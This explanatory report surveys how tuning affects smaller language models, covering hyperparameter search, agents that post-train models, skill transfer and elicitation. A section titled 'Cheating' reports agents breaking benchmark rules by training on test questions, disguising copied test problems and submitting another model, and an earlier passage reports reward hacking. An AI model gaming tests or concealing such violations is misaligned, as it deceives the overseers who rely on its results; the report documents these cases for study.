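$$w = \exp\left(-\lambda\left[p \ln\frac{p}{0.5} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.5}\right]\right)$$

A problem that the model solves half the time gets the full weight of 1. With $\lambda$ set to 1 for illustration, a problem it solves once in eight attempts gets about 0.73. Training thus concentrates on problems that the model can solve, but not reliably.

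The table can't show how much of the gain came from these changes, because the teams also used different training data and Xu and colleagues report no experiment that separates the two. They took most of their data from public collections and generated some themselves. The $7,800 covers 3,900 processor-hours of training, but not staff or the cost of producing the public data.

Tuning can easily fail to help. Xu and colleagues say that many academic projects using the same base model scored well below 20% on AIME 2024, and one well-known method reached only 6.87%, about the same as the base model's original score.

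### Three billion weights

Xu, Liu and colleagues applied an extended version of the procedure to Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which has 3 billion weights (*VibeThinker-3B*, 2026). The model first learned from stronger models' solutions, several for each problem, and then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science in turn. Like the makers of ether0, the researchers collected good answers from the separate stages and trained a single model on them. They don't state what the training cost.

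VibeThinker-3B scored 94.3% on AIME 2026, about the same as DeepSeek V3.2, a model with 671 billion weights. It also passed 123 of 128 first attempts on programming contests held between late April and the end of May 2026, shortly before its release in June. GPT-5.2 passed 122 and GPT-5.3-Codex passed all 128.

The researchers improved the finished model's results by using more computation on each problem. The model wrote 32 solutions, picked out five key claims from each, and judged whether each claim held. Each solution's vote was weighted in proportion to the fifth power of the share of its claims that held. One bad claim in five therefore cut a solution's vote to about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This method raised the AIME 2026 score to 97.1%.

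Knowledge improved much less. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, VibeThinker-3B scored 70.2%, while most of the leading models in the comparison scored between 80% and 92%. Xu and colleagues suggest that a small model can hold a compact set of reasoning skills but has too few weights to store a wide range of facts. The scores fit that explanation, but the training may also have contributed to the gap, because the researchers spent most of their effort on problems with checkable answers.

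### Where the method breaks

Reinforcement learning of this kind needs a reliable way to check the model's answers, which many tasks lack. When DeepSeek used a trained reward model to score helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems. The model had learned to exploit the reward model, a failure known as reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used preference scores only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. For tasks such as writing, it relied more on human examples.

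A check can also be too slow. Testing a change to a large program takes much longer than comparing two numbers, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering. R1 improved only modestly there, solving 49.2% of the problems on one test, while DeepSeek-V3 solved 42.0%.

The model must also find some correct answers itself. If it solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, all the answers in a group of 16 will be wrong about 85% of the time, and most of the computation on that problem will be wasted. Before each stage of reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues dropped problems that VibeThinker-3B always or never solved.

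Weak base models may fail for other reasons as well. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models of 7 and 16 billion weights did not meaningfully improve on AIME, and they began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek concluded that the base model has to be large enough, but its results suggest that size isn't the only factor. Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the version tuned by its developer.

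Test questions in the training data can make a gain look larger than it is. Xu and colleagues describe a dispute over whether Qwen2.5's pre-training data included a popular mathematics test, which might explain why the model improved even when researchers rewarded wrong answers. They argue that leakage can't explain their own results on AIME 2025, because their base model came out months before the exam. That rules out leakage during pre-training, but not during tuning, which they did after the questions were public.

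To keep test questions out of the tuning data, they removed examples that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts from its pre-training data with a similar filter, but acknowledges that the method misses paraphrased questions. Tests released after training are better evidence. R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems on an AIME 2025 paper that appeared after its training, so memorised questions can't account for most of its ability. The recent programming contests provide the same kind of evidence for VibeThinker-3B.

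### Tests that no longer separate leading models

AIME has become too easy to rank the best models. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, all the large models with an AIME 2026 score got between 89.8% and 95.8%, a difference of less than two problems on a 30-problem exam. VibeThinker-3B scored 94.3%, which is within that range, but a small model can match a much stronger one when both score close to the maximum.

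Some of the gap returns on harder problems. VibeThinker-3B beat Gemini 3 Pro on AIME 2026, 94.3% to 91.7%. But Gemini 3 Pro led 83.1% to 76.4% on IMO-AnswerBench, which has 400 problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level.

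## Can better settings alone produce a large gain?

Someone who has chosen a model, a training method and a set of examples still has to pick settings, which researchers call hyperparameters. A person or a program fixes these before training, unlike the model's weights, which training changes. Examples include the rank of a LoRA add-on and the ε in GRPO. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, usually matters most. If it is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, the model has learned little by the time training ends. Other hyperparameters control how long training lasts, or how strongly it discourages the model from memorising its examples (regularisation).

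Programs that learn nothing can have such settings too, and some of the largest gains on record come from one of these.

### How automatic configuration works

A person tuning by hand usually changes one setting, tries the result on some sample problems, and keeps the change if it helps. *Automatic Algorithm Configuration based on Local Search* (Hutter, Hoos and Stützle, 2007) presents ParamILS, a tool that automates this. Settings interact, so two changes may help together when neither helps alone. When no single change helps any more, ParamILS makes several random changes at once, improves the result one change at a time, and continues from either the new result or the previous best, whichever is better. An advanced version saves time by dropping poor combinations of settings after a few sample problems and testing promising ones on more.

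Other tools also build a statistical model of the results so far. For any untried combination of settings $x$, the model predicts a score $f(x)$ and how uncertain that prediction is. If lower scores are better, a common rule is to try next whichever combination has the highest expected improvement on the best score yet:

$$EI(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; f_{best} - f(x))\right]$$

Suppose one combination of settings is certain to improve the score by 1 point. For another, the model predicts an average change of zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A bad result wastes only the trial, so the second combination has an expected improvement of about 2 points (0.4 × 5), and the tool tries it first. The tool then updates the model and repeats the process.

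### A 500-fold speed-up in 2007

The best-known early success is Spear, a program for finding errors in hardware and software. Spear takes a long logical formula and looks for a way to set each variable to true or false so that the whole formula is true. If the formula describes a program going wrong, a solution shows a bug. Spear guesses a value for a variable, works out what follows, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Its 26 settings control choices such as which variable to guess next and when to start again, and allow about 8 × 10¹⁷ combinations.

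Domagoj Babić, Spear's developer, had spent a week tuning it by hand. In *Boosting Verification by Automatic Tuning of Decision Procedures*, Hutter, Babić and colleagues (2007) then ran ten parallel copies of ParamILS for two days on hardware problems and three days on software problems. Among problems held back from the search, the average time on those the hand-tuned version could solve fell from 341 to 75 seconds for hardware, a factor of 4.5, and from 787 to 1.35 seconds for software, a factor of more than 500.

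The hand-tuned Spear was a weak baseline on software problems, though. MiniSAT, a leading solver of the time, averaged 161 seconds on the full set. The tuned Spear averaged 1.5 seconds, which is still more than a hundred times faster, although nobody had tuned MiniSAT for these problems. A version of Spear configured with ParamILS also won a category of a 2007 solver competition, according to University of British Columbia's *SAT algorithms we configured & parameter values considered*.

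In an earlier round of tuning for general use, Hutter and colleagues stopped every run after ten seconds to save time. The resulting settings handled hard problems better than the hand-tuned ones did, though the researchers had expected the new settings to do poorly on them.

### Why the average moved so far

With the hand-tuned settings, Spear solved some problems in under a second and needed more than a day for others. An average over such times depends mostly on the slowest few. MiniSAT averaged 161 seconds over all 302 software problems, but only 30 seconds over the 298 that the hand-tuned Spear could also solve. The other four must have averaged nearly 10,000 seconds and together taken about four-fifths of the total time. A setting that greatly speeds up a few such problems will lower the average a lot, even if the other problems take as long as before.

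Solvers get stuck because early guesses decide which part of a huge search space they explore. Hutter and colleagues found one problem that Spear solved in 0.34 seconds at one rounding precision but had not solved after 6,000 seconds at another. Luck can make a large difference in solving time on a single problem, but it can't explain the main result, because the tuned Spear solved all 302 held-back problems in under 20 seconds each.

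The gain looks much smaller by other measures. The settings for general use cut the average time on software problems 78-fold, but on a mixed set of test problems their geometric mean speed-up, which gives extreme cases less weight, was only 21%. With a limit of ten hours per problem, the fully tuned Spear solved 302 software problems instead of 298, and 291 of 377 hardware problems instead of 287. The speed-up therefore helps a great deal if someone has to check thousands of formulas a day, but very little if they can wait overnight for each answer.

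### Old designs with better settings

Better settings have also changed which language model design looked best. Before today's designs, most language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. The LSTM, from 1997, was the standard design, but by 2016 newer ones had overtaken it in published tests. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tuned the LSTM and two newer designs with the same automatic search over six or seven settings, mostly for regularisation. The table gives each design's perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

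| Design | Best earlier result at a similar size | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (1997) | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network (2016) | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS cell, designed by an automatic search (2016) | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last to first. Melis and colleagues think it gained most because the inventors of the newer designs had already tuned them more thoroughly, which is hard to avoid while developing a design. Some of the gain came from a small extra layer that the search could add to the network, rather than from settings. On a third collection of text, where regularisation mattered least, the LSTM and the highway network performed about equally.

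The search took about 1,500 training runs for a typical model. Trying every combination of five values for six settings would have taken 5⁶ = 15,625 runs (the paper gives 6⁵, or nearly 8,000, which seems to be a slip). Each run trains a model from scratch, so even the shorter search took little compute only because these models were tiny, with 10 or 24 million weights.

Liu, Ott and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about BERT, a Google model from 2018 that learned by filling in missing words. In *RoBERTa* (2019), they kept BERT's design but trained it for longer, on about ten times as much text and with more examples per step, and dropped one of its two training exercises. The result matched or beat the newer models that had overtaken BERT, and they concluded that Google had stopped training BERT far too early. Like the LSTM's, BERT's published scores had partly reflected how much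 effort people had put into getting good results from it. The extra pre-training was expensive, though, so this isn't an example of a cheap change.

### Agents that search for settings

AI agents can now do much of this trial and error. In early 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a program in which a language model edits the training code of a much smaller model, runs the code for five minutes, checks the score and tries again. Fortune (2026) reports that over two days an agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. Together, these changes cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

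*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on Karpathy's task, giving each 24 hours of processor time and three runs. Some methods could change only 14 settings, such as the learning rates and the number of layers, while one agent could rewrite the training code freely. The table gives average results for five of the methods in bits per byte, which measures how well the small model predicts text (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 is a frontier model, but the model being trained had only about 50 million weights.

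| Method | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | 0.991 |
| Agent limited to the 14 settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 |
| Random choice of the 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent free to edit the code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a statistical search method from 2011 | 0.9768 |
| Hybrid of a statistical method and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

When limited to the 14 settings, the agent did worse than random choice because it soon settled on a narrow range of values. When Claude could edit the code, it did about as well as a 15-year-old method. The hybrid did best, but by a small margin. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) argues more generally that agents offer little beyond the older tools if they only adjust numbers within a fixed design.

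All of the gains were small, and none looks like a jump. Even the hybrid improved on Karpathy's settings by only 1.7%. However, a small change in bits per byte can correspond to a fair amount of training time, as the 11% saving suggests.

### Agents that do the whole job

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much more freedom. Each agent received a small base model with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, a test to improve on, internet access, and ten hours on a single H100 processor. It had to find or make its own training data and could use any method. The rules forbade training on the test questions, changing the scoring program, or submitting a different model. Four base models and seven tests made 28 combinations.

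Nearly all the agents relied on supervised fine-tuning. Only the Claude models used reinforcement learning, and they usually didn't. When they did, it was always as a second stage. The table compares the average scores for Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the March 2026 version, with those for the models as tuned by their own makers. The "better prompt" column gives the untuned models' scores when the prompt included solved examples and left out the chat format used in the first column.

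| Test | Base model | Base model, better prompt | Tuned by the agent | Tuned by the makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
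| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The agent tripled the average score, but a better prompt alone would have achieved most of that. The agent's lead over the better prompt comes almost entirely from function calling, in which a model must write a command for another program in exactly the right form. Base models almost never get the form right, and a short round of training fixes this. On the other six tests, the agent did about as well as the better prompt or worse.

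In three cases, a model tuned by an AI agent beat the version tuned by the model's makers. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI agent, tuned Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. On the same test, an agent's version of SmolLM3-3B scored 91%, compared with 84% for its makers' version. The third lead, 33% to 31% on a science test, is too small to mean much. The makers spent thousands of processor-hours on tuning, but their models also had to converse, write code and refuse harmful requests, while the agents trained a separate copy for each test.

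### Cheating

Rank and colleagues had a language model inspect the code and data from each run for rule violations. In the larger round of testing, it flagged 23 violations by five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, had the most, with 12 in 84 runs. In one, it copied programming problems from the test and changed the names of the functions, apparently to hide where they came from. MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 science questions, repeated ten times. Kimi K2.5 submitted the makers' version after several failed attempts at tuning.

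Flagged runs received the base model's score, so the table should be mostly free of violations. But the inspecting model can miss some, so the 89% on function calling deserves some caution. The agent that produced it often trained on the function-calling test questions, which the hosting website labels as training data, and did so with three of the four base models.

### Later results

Scores have risen quickly since. A later version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent, and *ANDES* (2026), a tool that helps agents generate training data, reached 33.4% in June. By November, *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had reported 36.4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The set-ups differ somewhat, and Gao and colleagues gave the agents more guidance and downloaded useful data for them in advance. All three scores are still well below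 the makers' 51.1%.

Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model to tune other models. They turned published research into 281 practice tasks, had frontier models attempt them, and kept 324 sessions that improved the model being tuned without obvious mistakes or cheating. Supervised fine-tuning on these sessions raised the score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion weights, from 13.1% to 29.95%. GPT-5.5, a frontier model, scored 27.8% in the same set-up at medium reasoning effort. A 9-billion-weight model's score rose from 7.7% to 16.5%, still less than the better prompt achieved without training.

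They also used a shorter version of the test, with five hours per run, which scores an agent from 0 for no improvement on the base model to 100 for matching the makers' version. The tuned 35-billion-weight model went from 5.8 to 53.3, so on these four tests a fairly small agent can close about half the gap between the base model and the makers' version.

### Where large gains from settings come from

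Better settings have generally produced large gains only where people had done little tuning before. Babić had spent a week hand-tuning on a few small and medium-sized problems, and the 500-fold gain came mainly from hard ones. The LSTM gained more than the designs whose inventors had tuned them recently. Tuning improved on Karpathy's expert-chosen settings by less than 2%, and METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found only small further gains on a model its developer had already tuned.

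Neglected settings don't guarantee a large gain, however. Babić had tuned Spear no more thoroughly for hard hardware problems than for hard software ones, but the gain on the hardware problems was only 4.5-fold. Long development doesn't always use up the gains either. The University of British Columbia's *Speedups Achieved*, a list of ParamILS results, gives speed-ups of 2 to 52 times for CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program whose makers had presumably tested its default settings at length. Default settings have to suit every customer, so they can be far from the best for any one kind of problem. This probably also explains how an agent with ten hours could beat Google at function calling. The ParamILS list, like most published tuning results, records only successes.

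There is little evidence that settings alone can produce a jump in language models. Melis and colleagues also let their search make small changes to the network, RoBERTa was trained on much more text, and the agents in PostTrainBench chose their own training data. VibeThinker-1.5B made a large gain over a base model that many teams had already tuned, but it also used new methods and data. The clearest case of a large gain from settings alone is still Spear, which is not a trained model.

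## Can tuning for one skill produce another?

Tuning changes weights that a model also uses for other tasks, so it can improve or damage skills that nobody was trying to change. Researchers call such an improvement "transfer".

### How a gain could spread

Many tasks share parts. Solving an equation and finding a bug in a program both take several steps in the right order, and both go better if the model checks its work. Reinforcement learning rewards the whole answer, so when an attempt succeeds because the model detected a mistake and backtracked, training makes both behaviors more likely, along with the correct result. If the model uses some of the same weights to check its work in physics, its physics should improve too. Skill at using tools, such as running a program and reading the error messages, could spread in the same way.

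A small improvement in a skill that many tasks share can have a large effect on long tasks. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will solve the problem 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), but at 95% per step it will solve it 36% of the time. Every task that takes 20 such steps would improve threefold, whatever its subject. But if a task also needs a fact that the model knows only 30% of the time, better steps cannot raise the score above 30%.

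Narrow tuning can also make a model worse at other things, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The loss in supervised fine-tuning measures only how well the model does on the training examples. When a model is tuned on mathematics, a change to the weights that improves its mathematics lowers the loss even if it ruins translation. ether0, for example, lost the ability to hold a conversation while learning chemistry.

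### A survey of models tuned for mathematics

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 downloadable reasoning models, most of them tuned mainly on mathematics. Four of the tests covered mathematics, four covered other reasoning (programming, graduate-level science, planning and healthcare exams), and four covered tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage.

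For each test, they divided the tuned model's gain by the starting model's score. They then averaged these relative gains within each group of tests and compared the averages:

$$TI_{other} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{other}}{\Delta R_{math}}$$

$\Delta R$ is the average relative gain in a group, and TI is the transferability index. If mathematics scores double on average and other reasoning scores rise by 20%, the index is 20. A negative index means the other scores fell.

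On the non-reasoning tests, all nine listed models trained with supervised fine-tuning had a negative index, from −3 to −166, while five of the six trained with reinforcement learning had a positive one. The two methods differed less on other reasoning tests, where eight of the nine models trained with supervised fine-tuning improved.

But the starting models also differed. All six reinforcement learning models began as base models, while seven of the nine fine-tuned models began as versions their developers had already tuned to follow instructions. Those seven therefore had more room to fall on a test of following instructions.

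### One model trained in two ways

To remove that difference, Huan and colleagues trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B, with both methods on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, they used solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with correct answers. Reinforcement learning required only the final answers. The table gives average scores in per cent.

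| Group of tests | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for the reinforcement learning model on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning raised the programming score substantially, from 29.7% to 40.6%, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 21.9%. Neither kind of training included any programming problems.

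Other parts of the table are less impressive than they look. Most of the gain in other reasoning comes from one planning test, on which the base model scored 10.7% and both tuned models scored over 65%. The questions were multiple-choice, so a score as low as 10.7% probably reflects badly formatted answers. Without this test, the transferability index is about 15 for reinforcement learning and about zero for supervised fine-tuning. More than half of the non-reasoning gain after reinforcement learning comes from questions about a passage, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%.

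The losses may also be partly due to format. On a test of spotting made-up information, where guessing would get about half the questions right, the fine-tuned model's score fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. The model had probably stopped answering in the expected form, which is a real fault but different from losing the ability to tell true from false.

### Why imitation changed the model more

Huan and colleagues also measured how much each method changed the model. They used KL divergence to compare the probabilities that the model assigned to each token before and after training. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. On instruction-following prompts, the divergence was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after supervised fine-tuning on solutions written without extended reasoning.

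This fits how the two methods work. Most tokens in the model's own successful attempts were already likely and need little adjustment, whereas another model's wording may be unfamiliar throughout. When asked for a resignation email, the version fine-tuned on long solutions repeatedly produced words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are habits from mathematics that are no use in an email. After reinforcement learning, the words that changed most on mathematics problems were connectives such as "But" and "So". Connectives are useful in any argument, so this gives some support to the idea of a shared component.

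However, the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning was 50 times the rate for reinforcement learning. Developers often use a higher rate for fine-tuning, so the experiment is a fair comparison of two ordinary procedures, but it can't show how much of the damage came from imitation itself. A lower rate might have done less damage. Broader data didn't solve the problem. A version of the same base model in the survey was fine-tuned on 232,000 examples from subjects including chemistry and business, and its non-reasoning index was still −57.

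### From puzzles to mathematics

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, tested the idea of shared components more directly. They trained a 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 3, an open language model, only on puzzles that require satisfying a set of constraints, with no mathematics problems. On hard olympiad-style mathematics, what they call the model's capability ceiling rose from 16.0% to 36.0%.

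Researchers trained a classifier to sort passages of a model's reasoning into nine kinds of step, then tracked how sequences of these steps changed during training. Supervised fine-tuning on puzzles gave the model a set of steps that it also used in mathematics, and raised pass@32 on the hard problems by 7 points. During reinforcement learning, the researchers added a bonus for correct solutions to which a reference model assigned low probability, to keep the model from narrowing to too few approaches.

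This kind of ceiling measures what the model can solve in many attempts, so a user who asks once would see a lower score. The starting model had also been through its developer's own fine-tuning, which may well have included mathematics, so the puzzles could have revived a skill it already had. Even so, 20 points is a large gain from training in a different domain, and the experimenters know exactly what training they added.

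Transfer is less surprising between closely related tasks. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, using a separate program for each theorem to check its answers. Its score on MATH-500, a general set of mathematics problems, rose from 13% to 55% after supervised fine-tuning and to 65% after reinforcement learning. The researchers credit the transfer to reinforcement learning, but more than four-fifths of the gain on this test came from supervised fine-tuning. So training a model to imitate examples doesn't always prevent transfer, at least to a closely related task.

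### Transfer in one direction

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the training prompts and the source of the reward separately, using models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Training on ordinary chat prompts with a reward model as the judge improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics with an automatic check. But whatever the prompts, training with an automatic check soon stopped improving performance on open-ended tasks, which have no single right answer.

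If training on chat prompts raises mathematics scores nearly as much as training on mathematics problems, the problems probably taught these models little mathematics. Training may have strengthened a general skill, such as giving complete and orderly answers, or brought out mathematical skill that the models already had. In a table of scores, either effect would look like transfer from one skill to another.

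The order of training also matters. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model in one domain and then in another. Compared with training on science alone, adding mathematics afterwards lowered the science score by 12.9 points, while adding it first raised the score by 2.5 points. Reinforcement learning can therefore also cause forgetting, although Huan and colleagues found mild effects.

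Training in other domains raised logic and puzzle scores only a little. The researchers suspect that pre-training contains few such problems, so the model needs to be trained on them directly. Together with the OLMo result, this suggests that training on puzzles can help with mathematics more than the reverse, though the two experiments used different tests and training procedures.

### A frontier case in computer security

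The most prominent recent claims of untargeted gains concern frontier models, which appear here only for comparison. On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that the model's security capabilities "are a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". Agentic coding is programming in which the model uses tools and works through many steps on its own.

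In both statements, Anthropic explains where the skill came from, but it doesn't say that it left security out of the training. It has said elsewhere that it did not train the model specifically for security and regards the skill as a side effect of better coding. That is plausible, because a programmer who understands how code works can often see how it fails. But the two skills are so close that ordinary practice at fixing bugs is partly practice at finding security flaws.

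Outside evidence supports a large gain, at least in exploiting security flaws. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI built a single index from about fifteen security tests, most of which measure whether a model can exploit a flaw. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The improvement in finding flaws is less certain, because the announcement came with up to $100 million in usage credits and people may have searched harder. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) judged the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

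### A frontier case in biology

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reports that general-purpose models designed proteins using reasoning and code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to one of five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets.

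The Japanese site oaoage breaks down the results by target in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). One target accounted for 18 of the 35 successes and another for one, so the average is a poor guide to how the model would do on a new target. RFdiffusion, a model built for protein design, had a 19% success rate in its original paper, but the two figures come from separate experiments.

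In a second experiment, GPT-6 models redesigned the parts of six antibody fragments that touch the target, and 128 of the 182 designs (70%) bound. This task is much easier because it starts from molecules that already bind.

In computer tests of building a protein around a fixed structural feature, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2, which had designed the small proteins for the laboratory, scored slightly below RFdiffusion. OpenAI acknowledges that memorised examples may have raised some scores. Binding is only an early step towards a useful drug, which must also be stable and safe.

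### Was the domain really untargeted?

OpenAI uses "intrinsic" to mean that GPT-6 produced its designs without calling a specialised biology model. The term doesn't describe what GPT-6 was trained on. OpenAI had earlier trained GPT-4b micro, a model for protein work, so it had relevant data and experience. SecureBio also found, in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, that an earlier OpenAI model, released to a limited group in June 2026, excelled at running protein-design procedures. None of this shows that OpenAI trained GPT-6 on protein design, but it makes protein design a poor example of a field nobody had thought about.

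Calling a skill "untargeted" may mean that no tuning task came from its domain. A stricter definition would also require that nobody used scores in that domain to choose between versions of the model, since a developer can truthfully say that it did not train for a skill and still have picked the version that was best at it. Under either definition, the model will almost always have seen material on the subject, because pre-training data cover nearly everything people write about.

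The most convincing evidence would be a pair of training runs that differ only in whether they include tasks from the domain. If the skill appears in both, the domain tasks were not needed. Running this comparison is expensive for a frontier model but easy for a small one. Comparing scores from successive stages of training would be cheaper. If security scores rose while the model was practising only general programming, that would support Anthropic's explanation. An outside auditor could also search the tuning data for related tasks without making the data public.

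When a developer keeps its training data secret, outsiders can test a model's skill but have only indirect evidence of where the skill came from, such as the model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses. GPT-6 is good at several design tasks but weak at predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, which specialised models learn from large collections of known proteins. This pattern is a little more likely if GPT-6 relies on general knowledge than if OpenAI trained it intensively on protein data, but it could have other causes.

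### What carries over to modest systems

The frontier cases are weak evidence about modest systems. Mythos Preview was a new model, and neither company has published an experiment that separates the effects of tuning from those of pre-training. Better pre-training might account for much of either gain. Protein design also draws on knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology, and small models store fewer facts. When Huan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train their 14-billion-weight model on mathematics, its score on healthcare exams rose only from 37.6% to 40.2%.

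Security may be a better candidate for transfer in small models, because it is so close to programming. Epoch AI mentions a claim by the startup AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found. Recognising a known flaw is probably much easier than finding a new one, but the claim suggests that modest models have some of the necessary skill. Someone who tunes such a model for programming could improve its security skills without intending to.

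## Does tuning add ability or bring out what was already there?

A small model that can already recognise some security flaws may need only a little tuning to do so reliably. Researchers call this elicitation, where tuning brings out a latent capability that the model has the makings of but does not show when simply asked. Teaching instead adds something to the weights that was not there before. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the two can look the same from outside, because models with and without a latent capability can start from the same low score and both improve as they train on more data.

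Whether tuning adds an ability or brings out a latent one affects who can produce a jump. A few examples and a little computation may be enough to bring out a latent ability, so many people could do it. Teaching a new ability requires supplying the missing information, which takes more resources, and the amount needed is easier to predict. It may also be possible to measure a latent ability before anyone brings it out.

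### Counting the bits

Donoway and colleagues propose to distinguish adding ability from bringing out existing ability by measuring how much a model has to absorb during tuning. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), treats prediction as compression. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 50%, encoding that answer takes one bit. At 25% it takes two bits, and at 99% it takes almost none.

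They explain the measure with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of an untuned model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. She encodes the first answer using the model's probabilities and sends it to Bob, and both then train their copies on it in exactly the same way. She encodes the second answer with the updated model, and so on. Answers that the model already expects take few bits to send, and surprising ones take many. EDL is the total that Alice sends, minus what the same number of new answers would cost with the finished model:

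$$\text{EDL} = (b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_n) - n\,\bar{b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, and $b_i$ is the number of bits needed for answer $i$ after the model has trained on the earlier ones. $\bar{b}$ is the average number of bits per answer that the finished model needs on questions held back from training.

Suppose two models train on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per answer, and both end at 0.1 bits. One reaches 0.1 bits after 10 questions, so its EDL is 10 × 1.9 = 19 bits. The other improves steadily over all 1,000 questions, and its loss averages 0.95 bits above the final level, so its EDL is 950 bits. Both models start with the same score and end with the same score, but the second absorbed fifty times as much information.

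Memorising the training set does not raise EDL. If the answers are random, Alice needs 2 bits to send each one, and new answers still take 2 bits each after training, so EDL is about zero however well the model remembers the old ones. EDL can even be negative if training goes on so long that the model gets worse at new questions.

EDL depends on the training procedure as well as the model, since a poorly chosen learning rate slows learning and raises the total. A low EDL usually suggests that the ability was already there, but a very simple new rule might also take few bits to teach. A model that already has the relevant knowledge may learn only how to format its answers from its first few examples. Donoway and colleagues treat learning a format separately from gaining an ability.

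*Bits That Count*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, applies EDL to real language models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the relevant knowledge, a few bits from a single example were often enough for it to reach a large part of its best performance. Teaching a model knowledge it lacked took orders of magnitude more information to reach a similar level. In controlled experiments, the amount of information needed depended on whether the model had prior knowledge of the task, which is better evidence than comparing tasks that differ in many other ways.

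### Tuning a handful of numbers

Another way to limit how much tuning can teach is to limit how much of the model it can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, reports experiments that trained only a few randomly chosen weights. In the best case, training 10 to 100 weights closed half of the gap between the untuned model and a fully tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions.

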